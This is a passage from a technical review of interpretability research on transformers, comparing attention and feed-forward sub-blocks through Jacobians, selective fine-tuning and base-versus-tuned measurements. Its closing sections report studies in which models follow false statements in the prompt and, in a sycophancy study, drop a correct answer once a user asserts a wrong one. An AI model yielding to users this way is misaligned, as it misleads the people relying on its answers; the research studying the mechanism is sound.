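Fernando and Guitchounts also emphasise that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, which represent rotation combined with stretching. This is weak evidence that training produced them, because almost 99% of the eigenvalues are complex in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of independent, normally distributed random numbers, which has about 51 real eigenvalues on average.

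### Testing whether larger weights explain the bottleneck

The comparison with step 0 does not show whether the low effective rank comes from a learned pattern or just from larger Jacobian terms. Fernando and Guitchounts tested this by editing each layer's averaged Jacobian. They used the Schur decomposition, which writes a matrix in a suitable orthonormal basis as its eigenvalues plus a non-normal part. They removed the non-normal part, or replaced it with random numbers of the same total size, and multiplied the layers' Jacobians together again.

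| Version of each layer's Jacobian | Effective rank, Llama 3.1 8B | Effective rank, OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 7.1 | 55.5 |
| Non-normal part removed | 45.4 | 314 |
| Non-normal part replaced with random numbers | 216 | 349 |
| Same values in randomly chosen directions | 16.5 | 305 |

Replacing the non-normal part with random numbers of the same size did not produce the bottleneck, so size alone does not explain it. In untrained OLMo, scaling this part up or down made little difference. In the last row, the part kept its internal structure but was given new random directions in each layer. The effective rank stayed fairly low in Llama but rose almost to the level of the random replacement in OLMo, so the particular directions mattered much more in OLMo.

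This is good evidence that training puts a specific structure into the Jacobians. But the experiment edits matrices, not the model, so it does not show that the structure helps the model predict text. Also, a product of averaged Jacobians need not equal the average of their products, as the examples of averaging showed.

### Why the bottleneck cannot be assigned to either sub-block

Each Jacobian in the study covers a whole layer, so it combines the attention, feed-forward and interaction terms. Fernando and Guitchounts took hidden states from full texts but ran each layer on the last token alone, so attention could not move information between tokens.

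The learned structure could therefore come from the feed-forward network, the value and output matrices, the normalisation or a combination of these. It can't come from attention changing its weights in response to the input, because the measurement excludes those changes. A trained model might have equally strong learned structure in how its attention weights respond to the input, which this method would not detect.

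The one-token setting also weakens Fernando and Guitchounts's conclusion that the effective rank is an upper limit on the number of independent features a forward pass can carry from input to output. In normal text, changes in many earlier tokens can also reach the last position through attention, and the product of one-token Jacobians leaves out all of those paths. Effective rank isn't a strict limit either, since a direction with a small singular value can still carry information.

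To assign the bottleneck to a sub-block, a researcher would need to compute the attention, feed-forward and interaction terms separately, on full texts and at the same checkpoints. The result would also have to hold with size-matched random weights.

*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-2. The Jacobians of pretrained models of several sizes were 5 to 12 times further from orthogonal than at random initialisation. An orthogonal matrix stretches all directions equally, and the paper's measure of distance from orthogonality depends on the same shares pᵢ as effective rank. The result supports the finding that training makes the response more uneven, but it doesn't show which sub-block is responsible.

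### Sparser feed-forward Jacobians in trained models

In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied the feed-forward network alone. They trained one sparse autoencoder on its input and another on its output. Each autoencoder describes a vector with 32 active features, so the Jacobian between the active features has 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries. Each entry measures how much a small change in one input feature would change one output feature.

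They also trained a version with a penalty on large Jacobian entries, which encourages each output feature to depend on only a few input features. In one of the strongest connections, both features were active on tokens such as "didn" and "couldn", just before the "'t" of a negative contraction.

In layer 15 of Pythia-410M and layer 3 of Pythia-70M, the trained model had a smaller share of Jacobian entries above each of several small thresholds than the same model with re-initialised weights. The difference was modest with ordinary autoencoders and much larger with autoencoders trained with the penalty. The feed-forward network's response is therefore easier to describe as a small number of connections between features in a trained model than in one with random weights.

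The thresholds leave some doubt about whether the trained Jacobians are sparser or merely smaller. If four entries are all 0.02 and the threshold is 0.01, all four exceed it. If each shrinks to 0.008, none do, although the response is spread just as evenly. Farnik and colleagues raise this objection and answer it for the comparison between the two kinds of autoencoder. With the penalty, the sum of the absolute entries fell sharply while the largest entries stayed about the same, as we would expect from a sparser matrix. They do not report the same check for trained and random transformers.

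The sparsity also depends on the features, since each model has its own autoencoders. The result is about whether training creates a set of features in which the response is sparse. The Jacobian might not be sparse in the model's original coordinates.

Within those features, however, the Jacobian also predicts the effects of larger changes. When Farnik and colleagues reduced one input feature's activation by 1 (a typical activation is about 2.5), the Jacobian almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output feature for 97.7% of input-output feature pairs. Most of the exceptions had a near-zero derivative but a large actual change, because the feature was close to a point where the response jumps. These predictions are much more accurate than the first-order estimates of patching effects, but they only cover changes to one feature at a time within a single sub-block.

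The study shows that pretraining affects how the feed-forward network responds. It has no corresponding measurement for attention, so it does not show whether the feed-forward network has taken on a different role from attention.

### What happens without feed-forward networks

If the architecture forced feed-forward networks to store knowledge, a model trained without them should lack that knowledge. Ndubuaku and colleagues tested this in July 2026 by training transformers with only attention layers. Removing the feed-forward networks changes the number of parameters, the amount of computation and possibly the depth, so no single comparison is fair. They therefore compared one 20-layer attention-only model with 24 million parameters to three standard models. They trained all four on 105 billion tokens of synthetic text containing many worked-out chains of reasoning, and tuned the learning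 rate separately for each kind of model.

| What the standard model matches | Layers | Parameters | Standard model's lead in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 20 | 87 million | 0.470 nats |
| Training compute | 9 | 43 million | 0.263 nats |
| Number of parameters | 4 | 24 million | 0.006 nats |

A nat is the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms. A lead of 0.263 nats means the standard model gives the correct token about 30% more probability on geometric average, and a lead of 0.006 nats means about 0.6% more.

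At equal parameter counts, the attention-only and standard models perform almost equally well. The gap between them was nearly identical in two pairs of training runs, while a third pair favoured the attention-only model because the standard model became unstable near the end. The gap shrank with more training, from 0.046 nats at 5 billion tokens to 0.019 at 30 billion. Attention can take over most of the feed-forward networks' role in these small models, but the attention-only model needed five times as many layers and about twice the computation per token.

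The models differed more in which parts of a document they predicted well. Each training document has a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer. After training on 105 billion tokens, the attention-only model was slightly better on the reasoning and answers but worse by 0.038 nats on the questions, which come first and so give the model little earlier text to draw on. Ndubuaku and colleagues conclude that attention-only models are worse mainly at recalling information stored in their weights.

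Two of their other results support this. They predicted a gap of 0.02 to 0.05 nats on educational web text, which depends more on stored knowledge, and measured 0.040. The attention-only model did better on science questions that came with a supporting passage (74.2% correct against 66.1%) and worse on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage (11.1% against 13.4%).

The evidence for a specific loss of recall is nevertheless mixed. Ndubuaku and colleagues first predicted that the gap would be largest on answers to memorisation exercises, but it was not, and the attention-only model was ahead on them by the end of training. The LAMBADA result reversed when both models trained on web text (20.3% against 18.1%), and the 87-million-parameter standard model did no better on LAMBADA than the attention-only model. A weakness at the start of a document could also come from predicting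 common word sequences poorly rather than from failing to recall facts.

In standard models, the stable rank of the feed-forward network's second matrix kept growing through most of training, meaning that the matrix came to use more directions. In attention-only models, the stable rank of attention's output matrix grew this way instead. In both kinds of model, the query and key matrices settled within the first quarter of training. Stable rank does not measure knowledge directly, but this shift fits the idea that storage moves to whichever matrices write content into the residual stream.

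So the architecture does not seem to limit storage to feed-forward networks. Feed-forward networks cannot replace attention, because a model with only feed-forward networks could never use an earlier token. However, the largest models in the study had 87 million parameters and performed at about chance on a broad test of academic knowledge. We therefore do not know whether attention could replace feed-forward networks as easily in a model that stores many more facts.

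### Why feed-forward networks learn simple associations first

If attention can store associations, we need another reason why feed-forward networks usually do so. Chen and colleagues, who tested the prompt "Madrid is located in" on Pythia-1B, attribute this to what happens at the start of training.

In one task, a single trigger token appears repeatedly in each sequence. Half the time, the next token is a target that differs from sequence to sequence, and the other half it is a noise token that is the same in every sequence. Each sequence ends with the trigger, and the model must predict the next token. It has to use earlier parts of the sequence to predict the target, but only needs to recognise the trigger to predict the noise token.

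A two-layer transformer correctly learned to give the noise token a probability of about one half. When Chen and colleagues removed the second layer's feed-forward network, the model predicted the target with a probability of about 0.98. The feed-forward network had stored the noise association, and attention had learned to find the target. The model learned the noise token within the first few training steps, well before it learned to attend to earlier tokens.

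To explain the order, they analysed a simpler model with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer, both of which start with all weights at zero. They calculated how far one training step raises the noise token's logit above the highest of the others. For a learning rate η, a noise probability α and a vocabulary of N ordinary tokens, the increases are roughly

feed-forward: ηα

attention: ηα/N

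The difference comes from what each layer receives. The feed-forward layer receives the last token, which is always the trigger, so every example strengthens the same association. Attention initially averages over the whole sequence, so each token makes up only about 1/N of the average and the association is weaker. With α = 0.5 and N = 65, the association grows by 0.5η in the feed-forward layer and by about 0.008η in attention. The number of examples attention needs before the signal stands out from sampling noise also grows with N.

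According to a second theorem, once the feed-forward layer predicts the noise token, the remaining training signal leads attention to favour positions where the target follows the trigger over those where the noise token follows it. On this account, the two sub-blocks specialise because the feed-forward layer learns the easy part first and attention then learns the harder part.

Comparing the trained model with an untrained control would show that this division of labour is learned, because no association exists at the start. But the architecture also contributed. The feed-forward layer has an early advantage because it receives the last token directly, while attention has to learn which tokens to attend to. The comparison can therefore separate roles that the architecture forces from roles that emerge in training, but it can't show how strongly the architecture favoured the role that emerged.

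Chen and colleagues also trained the model without feed-forward networks. It still learned both parts of the task, and their analysis suggests that attention's value matrix stored the noise association in directions with small singular values. This agrees with the attention-only experiments in larger models.

Pythia-1B followed a similar order in pretraining. From about step 10, it gave a high probability to "the" after a preposition. In sentences where it should name the person who receives an object, it began to prefer the right name only after about 2,000 steps. Chen and colleagues applied the same kind of low-rank approximation as in the Madrid example to the model at step 14,000, keeping about 1% of one feed-forward matrix's rank. This raised the right name from 2.3 to 12.3 times as likely as "the".

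Like the Madrid example, this supports the theory, because removing feed-forward detail weakened the simple association and left the answer that comes from context. But Chen and colleagues searched for the layer, matrix and degree of approximation that worked best on each task, so the results show that at least one feed-forward matrix holds much of the association with "the" but are weaker evidence about feed-forward networks in general.

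The same kind of edit had mixed effects on school mathematics problems. With one worked example in the prompt, it raised Phi-3's accuracy from 56.0% to 66.1%. With eight examples, it lowered Phi-3's accuracy slightly, from 82.7% to 82.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 56.0% to 53.8%. The feed-forward detail that the edit removes is therefore not only a source of distracting common words, since it slightly helped both models when the prompt gave enough context.

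## What training only attention or only feed-forward layers reveals

Many claims about what attention and feed-forward networks do come from selective fine-tuning, in which researchers train one sub-block of a pretrained model and freeze the other. These experiments measure what the trained sub-block can learn from particular training data, with a particular learning rate and number of trainable weights. Suppose training only attention makes a model better at using documents in its prompt. To conclude that attention already handled such documents in the pretrained model, researchers must assume that components learn most easily what they already do.

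### From trainability to role

*Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) used LoRA to teach a model to apply mathematical theorems. LoRA leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and trains a low-rank matrix to add to each. On most benchmarks, training only the feed-forward networks worked about as well as training all layers, so the paper suggests that these networks may play the larger part in encoding theorems. But the comparison did not include training only attention. If that had worked equally well, the same reasoning would have suggested that attention plays the larger part.

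*Learning When to Attend* (2026) assumes the claim about roles. It freezes the feed-forward networks to preserve the knowledge they are thought to hold, and trains attention and normalisation on sequences of 128,000 tokens. This gives better results than training the whole model. The result fits the assumption, but changing fewer weights may also protect what a model knows, wherever the model stores it.

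Training only the attention layers can succeed even if attention contributed nothing to the pretrained model's output. Suppose a model's output is (a + f)x, where a comes from attention and f from the feed-forward network. In the pretrained model, a is 0 and f is 1, and the fine-tuning target is 3x. Training only a raises it to 2, and training only f raises it to 3. Both reach the target exactly.

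If we train both a and f by gradient descent with the same learning rate, each rises by 1. If the model instead stores f as 3φ and we train φ, the gradient for φ is three times as large and each unit of φ changes f by three, so f changes nine times as fast as a. Attention then contributes only 0.2 of the total change of 2, although the pretrained model computes the same function. How much each part learns therefore depends partly on how the model stores its weights.

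### Trainable weights, optimisation and the objective

Attention and feed-forward layers often have different numbers of trainable weights. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) tests whether Pythia-160M can memorise a passage with only its attention or only its feed-forward layers trainable. When the passage appeared once in every 10,000 examples, the model with frozen attention memorised 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as a fully trainable model. The paper concludes that feed-forward layers are strictly necessary for this kind of memorisation. But they hold 35% of the model's weights and attention holds 17%, so the model with frozen feed-forward layers had half as many weights to train. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) shows that attention can memorise associations without any feed-forward network, so feed-forward layers are at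 most necessary in that particular model and training setup.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that attention-only LoRA does worse than LoRA on feed-forward networks, even when its rank is raised to match the number of trainable weights. This is evidence that feed-forward networks are easier to adapt, but it doesn't show what they did before the adaptation.

The optimiser can also favour one sub-block. *GradES* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that feed-forward gradients in one layer of Qwen3-0.6B were two to three times as large as attention gradients during fine-tuning. Attention weights also settled two to three times sooner across five language models. Part of the difference in gradient size may come from the measure, which sums the absolute values of all entries and so tends to be larger for larger matrices. Training can also fail for reasons unrelated to a component's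 abilities. Ndubuaku and colleagues found that normalising queries and keys keeps deep attention-only models trainable.

The training objective can reverse the conclusion. In *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to classify sequences, including images fed in pixel by pixel. On the image task, training from labels gave 50.3% accuracy. Freezing attention at its random starting weights gave 53.5%, so training attention seemed to bring no benefit.

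They then trained the same architecture to fill in hidden parts of the same images before training it on the labels, and accuracy rose to 72.1%. To find out which weights produced the gain, they kept only some of the pretrained weights and reset the rest before training on labels. Accuracy was 71.4% when they kept attention, normalisation and the input embedding, but 49.5% when they kept the feed-forward networks instead of attention. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from attention, although it had looked dispensable when the model was trained only on labels. The experiment used image models rather than language models, but it shows that freezing a component under one objective can lead researchers to badly underestimate what it learns under another.

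### Training with documents in the prompt

Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) provide the most direct evidence about context in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with LoRA on multiple-choice questions about law, health, economics and psychology, each preceded by eight short, machine-written documents. At test time, the documents supported the right answer, supported a wrong one or were absent.

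Training both sub-blocks on relevant documents made the models depend on documents. When given supporting documents, Qwen3-4B was more accurate after training on relevant documents than after training on irrelevant ones (87.8% versus 81.2%). It was less accurate without documents (49.1% versus 54.4%) and with conflicting documents (22.3% versus 39.0%).

They then trained only attention or only the feed-forward networks, always with eight relevant documents. The table gives the accuracy of the attention-only version minus that of the feed-forward-only version, in percentage points:

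| Model | No documents | Supporting documents | Conflicting documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.9 | +4.5 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −1.9 | +9.0 | −10.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | −2.9 | +2.2 | −12.0 |

Attention-only training gave better results with supporting documents and much worse results with conflicting ones. The advantage of feed-forward-only training without documents is less certain. Uzunoglu and colleagues report it as statistically significant only for the 4B model. The accuracies in their full results are consistent with a test set of about 615 questions, so a 2.9-point gap is about 18 questions. Unless their significance test pools several runs, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

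If the LoRA matrices covered every weight matrix in a sub-block at equal rank, the feed-forward-only versions had 1.2 to 1.8 times as many trainable weights. This difference alone is unlikely to explain the results, because neither version is better in all three conditions. But the two versions may not have learned different skills. Attention-only training may have taught the models to rely more on the documents. They would then do better when the documents are right, do worse when they are wrong, and learn less of the material itself.

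Uzunoglu and colleagues call this causal evidence. It does show that the choice of which sub-block to update during training changes how strongly the tuned model relies on documents, but it doesn't show that the pretrained model divided the work in the same way. The feed-forward-only version still used its pretrained attention to read the documents, and every training example rewarded following them. If the training data had included unreliable documents, attention-only tuning might have taught the models to ignore them.

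Their gradient measurements also suggest that the training data affect where learning happens. In five models of up to 14 billion parameters and all four subjects, the ratio of average feed-forward gradient size to average attention gradient size was lower when training included relevant documents than when it included none. The difference was significant in 19 of 20 comparisons. The inputs with documents were also longer, which may account for part of the shift, since longer context windows also lowered the ratio in separate pretraining runs.

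### Swapping sub-blocks between two tuned models

Zheng and colleagues moved attention weights between their short-conversation and long-document models, and did the same with feed-forward weights. Both models were fully trained, so the experiment shows where the two tuned models differ but does not measure what each sub-block can learn alone.

They tested attention on school mathematics and the feed-forward networks on factual questions, and concluded that long-document training improves both. Their swaps in the two directions also show how much the rest of the weights matter:

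| Test | Sub-block they swapped | All weights from short model | Only that sub-block from long model | Everything else from long model | All weights from long model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Attention | 54.7% | 67.8% | 65.2% | 68.8% |
| Capital cities | Feed-forward | 90.0% | 92.4% | 90.6% | 92.6% |
| General factual questions | Feed-forward | 40.7% | 45.7% | 46.9% | 50.6% |

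In mathematics, the long-document model's attention weights alone raised accuracy by 13.1 points, and its non-attention weights alone raised it by 10.5. Together they added only 14.1, so either set alone provided much of the benefit. On capital cities, nearly all of the small gain came from the feed-forward weights. On general factual questions, the feed-forward weights added 5.0 points and the non-feed-forward weights added 6.2. The usual view that feed-forward layers store facts therefore fits the results for capitals but not those for factual questions in general.

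Zheng and colleagues also tested the tuned models with false statements. For example, they told the models that the Chinese city of Shijiazhuang is a new city in the United States, then asked whether it was in China. The short-conversation model answered correctly 99.8% of the time and the long-document model 50% of the time. The researchers interpret the difference as a shift from knowledge in the feed-forward networks towards context that attention supplies. But they did not swap sub-blocks in this test, so it measures the whole model and can't show which part caused the difference. The two training sets differed in content as well as length.

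### Equalising the size of the updates

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tests a similar inference about layers. Fine-tuning usually changes late layers most, which could reflect how the model organises information. But late layers are also closer to the loss and often receive larger gradients, so the pattern might only reflect larger updates.

Across 240 runs on 15 models, Billa rotated the hidden states from before and after fine-tuning into the best possible alignment, then compared them at seven depths. A line fitted to the changes had a positive slope, meaning that change increased towards the output, in 189 of 190 runs with ordinary training.

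The control equalises the updates. After each training step, Billa rescaled the update ΔW of every layer so that ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖ was 0.001, where W contains all of the layer's weights. The direction of each layer's update stayed the same. If larger updates to late layers caused the pattern, the slope should disappear. These are the results when the models continued to train on their original language-modelling objective:

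| Model | Arrangement of sub-blocks | Slope, ordinary training | Slope, equalised updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

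The pattern held in all three small sequential models, weakened in CodeGen and disappeared in Pythia-160M. In the larger models, the order reversed. The results also depended on the objective. With contrastive objectives, which train a model to give two versions of the same sentence similar vectors, the slope stayed positive in BERT but became negative in 6 of 8 tests on the small decoder models. Across all objectives, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 tests on small sequential models and 3 of 8 on parallel ones, although one of those three slopes was only 0.018.

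Larger updates therefore don't fully explain late-layer change, but it isn't a fixed property of pretrained models either. The control also has side effects. Billa suggests that contrastive objectives give early layers almost no gradient in decoder models, and that rescaling therefore turns noise into full-sized updates. In Pythia-160M, the slope was zero, but the change peaked at 0.96 in the middle of the model, compared with 0.37 near the input and 0.48 at the output. The changes were also about 2 to 11 times as large as in ordinary training, so the control affected how much the model changed as well as where. A late hidden state also includes the changes made by all earlier layers, so some positive slope could remain even if every layer changed equally.

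### The same control for attention and feed-forward networks

Billa's control rescales each layer's update as a whole, so the feed-forward network can still change faster than attention within a layer. Suppose attention's weights have a norm of 20 and their proposed update has a norm of 0.01, while the feed-forward weights have a norm of 40 and an update of 0.08. The relative updates are 0.0005 and 0.002. Rescaling multiplies both by the same number, so the feed-forward network still changes four times as fast relative to its weights' norm.

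To equalise them, we have to rescale each sub-block separately. For layer ℓ and sub-block s, where s is attention or the feed-forward network, the update becomes

W_ℓ,s ← W_ℓ,s + τ × (‖W_ℓ,s‖ / ‖ΔW_ℓ,s‖) × ΔW_ℓ,s

With τ = 0.001, the control doubles attention's update to 0.02 and halves the feed-forward update to 0.04, so each sub-block changes by 0.1% per step. In selective fine-tuning, we would use the same τ and number of steps in the attention-only and feed-forward-only runs. With LoRA, ΔW should be the change in the product of the trained matrices, and W should be the full weight matrix they modify. LoRA normally starts with that product at zero, so if W were the product itself, the first update would have to be zero.

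This control still depends on how the model stores its weights. If we multiply a value matrix by 10 and divide the output matrix by 10, attention computes the same function. But if both matrices started with a norm of 1, their combined norm rises from about 1.4 to 10, so the control allows an update about seven times as large.

We could instead equalise the effect on each sub-block's output. Let D be the Jacobian of that output with respect to the sub-block's weights, over a fixed set of texts. To first order, an update ΔW changes the output by D ΔW. Multiplying the update by

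c = κ / ‖D ΔW‖

makes this change have size κ for either sub-block. D ΔW is a Jacobian-vector product, so it is practical to compute. This version removes the dependence on how we scale the value and output matrices, although the direction of the update still depends on it. Billa mentions a related alternative, which would weight updates by their effect on the model's predictions but cost more to compute.

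Neither control shows that layers we can train to do something already did it in the pretrained model. If attention-only training still improves the use of documents more than feed-forward-only training after we equalise the size of the updates, larger updates are a less likely explanation, but the attention layers could still be learning something new.

### What the base model's Jacobian can add

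A Jacobian split of the untouched base model describes the model before fine-tuning, which selective fine-tuning does not do directly. But it is with respect to hidden states, while training uses derivatives with respect to weights. Suppose a weight matrix W receives an input z, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output Wz. The gradient for W is then

∇_W L = g zᵀ

Its norm is ‖g‖ × ‖z‖, where g depends on everything after the matrix and z on everything before it. The norm has no separate factor for the sub-block's response to a small change in its input, which is what A and F measure.

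If attention's output matrices are all zero, for example, attention contributes nothing and its Jacobian A is zero. Those matrices can still receive a large gradient, because the value vectors they multiply need not be zero. Training can then teach attention to use documents, even though it didn't before. Conversely, a sub-block with a large Jacobian receives no gradient if the model already fits the training data perfectly.

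The base model's Jacobian is most useful for testing the prediction that, if attention-only training strengthened an existing mechanism, the heads it changed most should already have affected the answer before training. We could give the base model questions with supporting documents and measure how the right answer's score responds to small changes in the document tokens through each of those heads, measuring the value and routing paths separately. A strong response, with a much weaker one in a model of the same size with random weights, would support the claim that the mechanism already existed. A response near zero would suggest that fine-tuning created it.

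A response through attention as a whole would not be enough, because any response to the document must pass through attention. Much of that response may also belong to the interaction term rather than to attention alone.

To test claims about stored knowledge, we could ask factual questions without providing documents and change the hidden state of the subject, such as the name of a country. A strong response through feed-forward networks would be consistent with knowledge being stored there. If the response through attention's value and output matrices were just as strong, we would need more evidence to claim that feed-forward networks hold the knowledge.

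A weak response is inconclusive, however, because concentrated attention produces almost no routing response even when the model depends on it. Fine-tuning can also change the weights so much that the original derivatives no longer describe the model. Comparing the same component before and after fine-tuning would show what changed. Removing the heads from the base model would test whether it already needed them. That test is worth running even when the Jacobian gives a clear answer, because gradients and ablations can disagree.

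## Comparing the same component before and after fine-tuning

Some of the most detailed Jacobian measurements come from fine-tuned models. They describe the tuned model accurately, but either pretraining or fine-tuning could have produced the measured behavior. To tell which, we need to repeat the measurement on the base model with the same text.

### Tuned models in the Jacobian studies

| Study | Tuned model | Measurement |
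|---|---|---|
| Jaca and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Phi-4-mini-instruct | Norms of attention and feed-forward Jacobians |
| Khemais | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Single heads' responses to an earlier token, and a circuit of six components |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | Gemma 4 E4B, instruction-tuned | Whole-layer Jacobians |

DeepSeek made Jaca and colleagues' main model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a larger model's reasoning. The spectral norms in both sub-blocks may already have been above 1 before fine-tuning, or fine-tuning could have raised them from below 1 or lowered them from much higher values. A control with random weights would not show which of these happened, because it differs from the tuned model by both pretraining and fine-tuning.

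Khemais's bounds on attention hold for any weights, so they are correct both before and after fine-tuning. They may be looser for one model than the other, because the base model's responses could be much larger or smaller than the tuned model's.

Fernando and Guitchounts found opposite patterns in OLMo and Gemma for entries that bridge several groups. Instruction tuning might explain the contrast, but so might Gemma's architecture or pretraining data, since the two models come from different families.

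### Two reasons a Jacobian can change

Let J_B and J_T be the Jacobians of the same layer with base and tuned weights. On the same text, let h_B and h_T be the hidden states that enter this layer in the two models. Then

J_T(h_T) − J_B(h_B) = [J_T(h_B) − J_B(h_B)] + [J_T(h_T) − J_T(h_B)]

The first bracket is the effect of the changed weights at the same hidden state. The second is the effect of the changed hidden state under the new weights. The identity is exact because the two J_T(h_B) terms cancel. Computing both brackets requires one extra evaluation of the tuned layer, using the base model's hidden states as input.

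The size of each part depends on the order in which we make the two changes. Suppose a feed-forward network adds −0.2m² before fine-tuning and −0.3m² afterwards, while its input m rises from 1 to 2. These are the possible slopes:

| Weights | Base input, m = 1 | Tuned input, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Tuned | −0.6 | −1.2 |

The slope changes by −0.8 in total. If we change the weights first, they account for −0.2 and the input for −0.6. If we change the input first, each accounts for −0.4. Reporting all four slopes avoids choosing an arbitrary order, much as reporting FA separately does within a layer.

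Within a layer, fine-tuning attention alone can also change the feed-forward network's Jacobian. In the earlier one-number layer, the input is 2, attention adds 0.5x − 2 and the feed-forward network adds −0.2m². Suppose fine-tuning changes only attention, which now adds 0.5x − 1. Attention's Jacobian is still 0.5. But m rises from 1 to 2, so F goes from −0.4 to −0.8, FA goes from −0.2 to −0.4, and the layer's Jacobian falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The entire change appears in the feed-forward and interaction terms, although the feed-forward weights are the same. To find out whether a change in those weights has altered the feed-forward network's response, we need to evaluate both versions of that network at the same m, not just at the same layer input.

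The second bracket also includes the effect of normalisation. If fine-tuning makes the hidden state 25% longer without changing its direction, A and F become a fifth smaller even if the weights stay the same.

Subtracting the two Jacobians before taking a norm is also safer than comparing their norms. Suppose a head responds only to one direction, with a strength of 2, in the base model, and only to a perpendicular direction, with the same strength, in the tuned model. Both Jacobians have a Frobenius norm of 2, so comparing the norms would show no change. The norm of their difference is about 2.8.

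### Text, templates and token positions

Both models should process exactly the same tokens. If each model writes its own answer, the texts soon diverge, and a difference between the Jacobians could come from the different tokens instead of the weights.

Chat templates make this comparison harder. An instruction-tuned model normally receives each message between markers that show who is speaking. If only the tuned model gets the template, the template's effects mix with those of fine-tuning. Running both models with and without the template gives four measurements. A difference between the models on plain text can't come from the template, whereas a difference that appears only with the template may depend on the chat format. The base model's results with the template need some caution, because it may have had little or no training on the markers.

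The template also moves the message to later positions, so researchers should compare the response at the same word, not the same position number. This matters most for a word that comes first without the template, because attention has no routing path at the first position.

The texts should include ordinary web pages as well as instructions. Fine-tuning might change a head's response to requests while leaving its response to an encyclopedia article almost unchanged. If we used only instructions, we could mistake a chat-specific change for a general one.

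Finally, researchers need to know how much their measurement varies when the model stays the same. They could split the texts into two halves and compare the base model's results on each. If the ten most important heads overlap by 70% between halves, a 70% overlap between the base and tuned models is no evidence that fine-tuning changed anything. If one sub-block changes more than the other, training with updates of equal size, as in the extension of Billa's control, would help show whether larger updates caused the difference.

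### Heads that weigh the prompt against memory

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) meets several of these conditions. It compares base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on identical tokens, without a chat template. Each prompt states something false, such as that Tokyo is the capital of Russia, and then stops just before naming the capital again. The model can either follow the prompt or rely on what it learned in training.

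They scored each attention head by how much a small change in its output would shift the model between the two answers. This score is a first-derivative measure, so it is similar to a Jacobian comparison. In Llama, eight of the base model's ten highest-scoring heads were also in the tuned model's top ten. In Qwen and Gemma, nine were.

In a separate analysis, they listed the ten heads that pulled most towards the prompt's answer and the ten that pulled most towards the remembered one. They measured overlap as the number of shared heads divided by the number of different heads in the two lists, and averaged it over the two kinds of head. They also compared the 50 most important connections between components:

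| Model | Overlap of heads | Overlap of connections | Followed the prompt, base | Followed the prompt, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.61 | 67.5% | 26.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 64.5% | 22.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.82 | 0.54 | 87.0% | 36.9% |

Fine-tuning made the models much less likely to accept a brief false statement, but most of the important heads stayed the same. All six models followed the same falsehood at least 88% of the time when it appeared in a longer passage with invented evidence.

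Ablation supports the claim that the same kind of head matters before and after fine-tuning. When Pandere and colleagues replaced the outputs of the five strongest context heads with their averages, the rate at which base Gemma followed the prompt fell from 87% to about 4%. In tuned Gemma, it fell from 37% to about 3%. The relative reductions before and after tuning were also similar in Qwen (64% and 55%) and Llama (46% and 38%). Ablating random sets of five heads from the upper half of the network had almost no effect on average.

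They conclude that fine-tuning reweights an existing circuit instead of building a new one. This is probably right for the attention heads, but some of the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Qwen's overlap barely passes the 0.6 threshold they set in advance, and the overlap for its memory heads alone is 0.54. They compared the overlaps with those of randomly chosen heads, which would rarely exceed 0.05. The comparison rules out wholesale replacement, but without repeated measurements on the same model we can't tell how much of the remaining difference is noise. Questions about athletes and their sports also make up 61% to 70% of the prompts.

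The cause of the change in behaviour is less clear. Each head's preference was scored from −1 for memory to 1 for context. The average score changed by −0.009 in Llama, +0.003 in Qwen and −0.046 in Gemma. In Qwen, the average therefore moved very slightly towards context, even though the model became far less likely to follow the prompt. These averages don't account for how strongly each head contributes. The lists also contain only attention heads, so changes in the feed-forward networks could be responsible for much of the change in behaviour.

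### Heads that carry a stated answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied questions that a model answers correctly until the user states a wrong answer. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the user's opinion. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and measured how far the model returned to its original answer.

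Some heads affect any choice between answers, whether or not the user states an opinion. To identify them, the researchers made a third set of prompts without opinions and swapped the letters of two answer options. Heads from layer 17 onwards mattered in both settings, so they appear to retrieve the answer. A group of earlier heads mattered only when the user stated an opinion, and these appear to carry the opinion to the end of the prompt.

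To find out whether these heads existed before fine-tuning, they repeated the experiment on the base model. A base model has no established convention for who "I" refers to, so for both models they replaced the user's opinion with a plain assertion of the wrong answer.

| Comparison of base and tuned models | Early heads | Late heads |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the heads' effects | 0.68 | 0.96 |
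| Heads in both top tens | 7 | 9 |
| Slope of tuned effects against base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |

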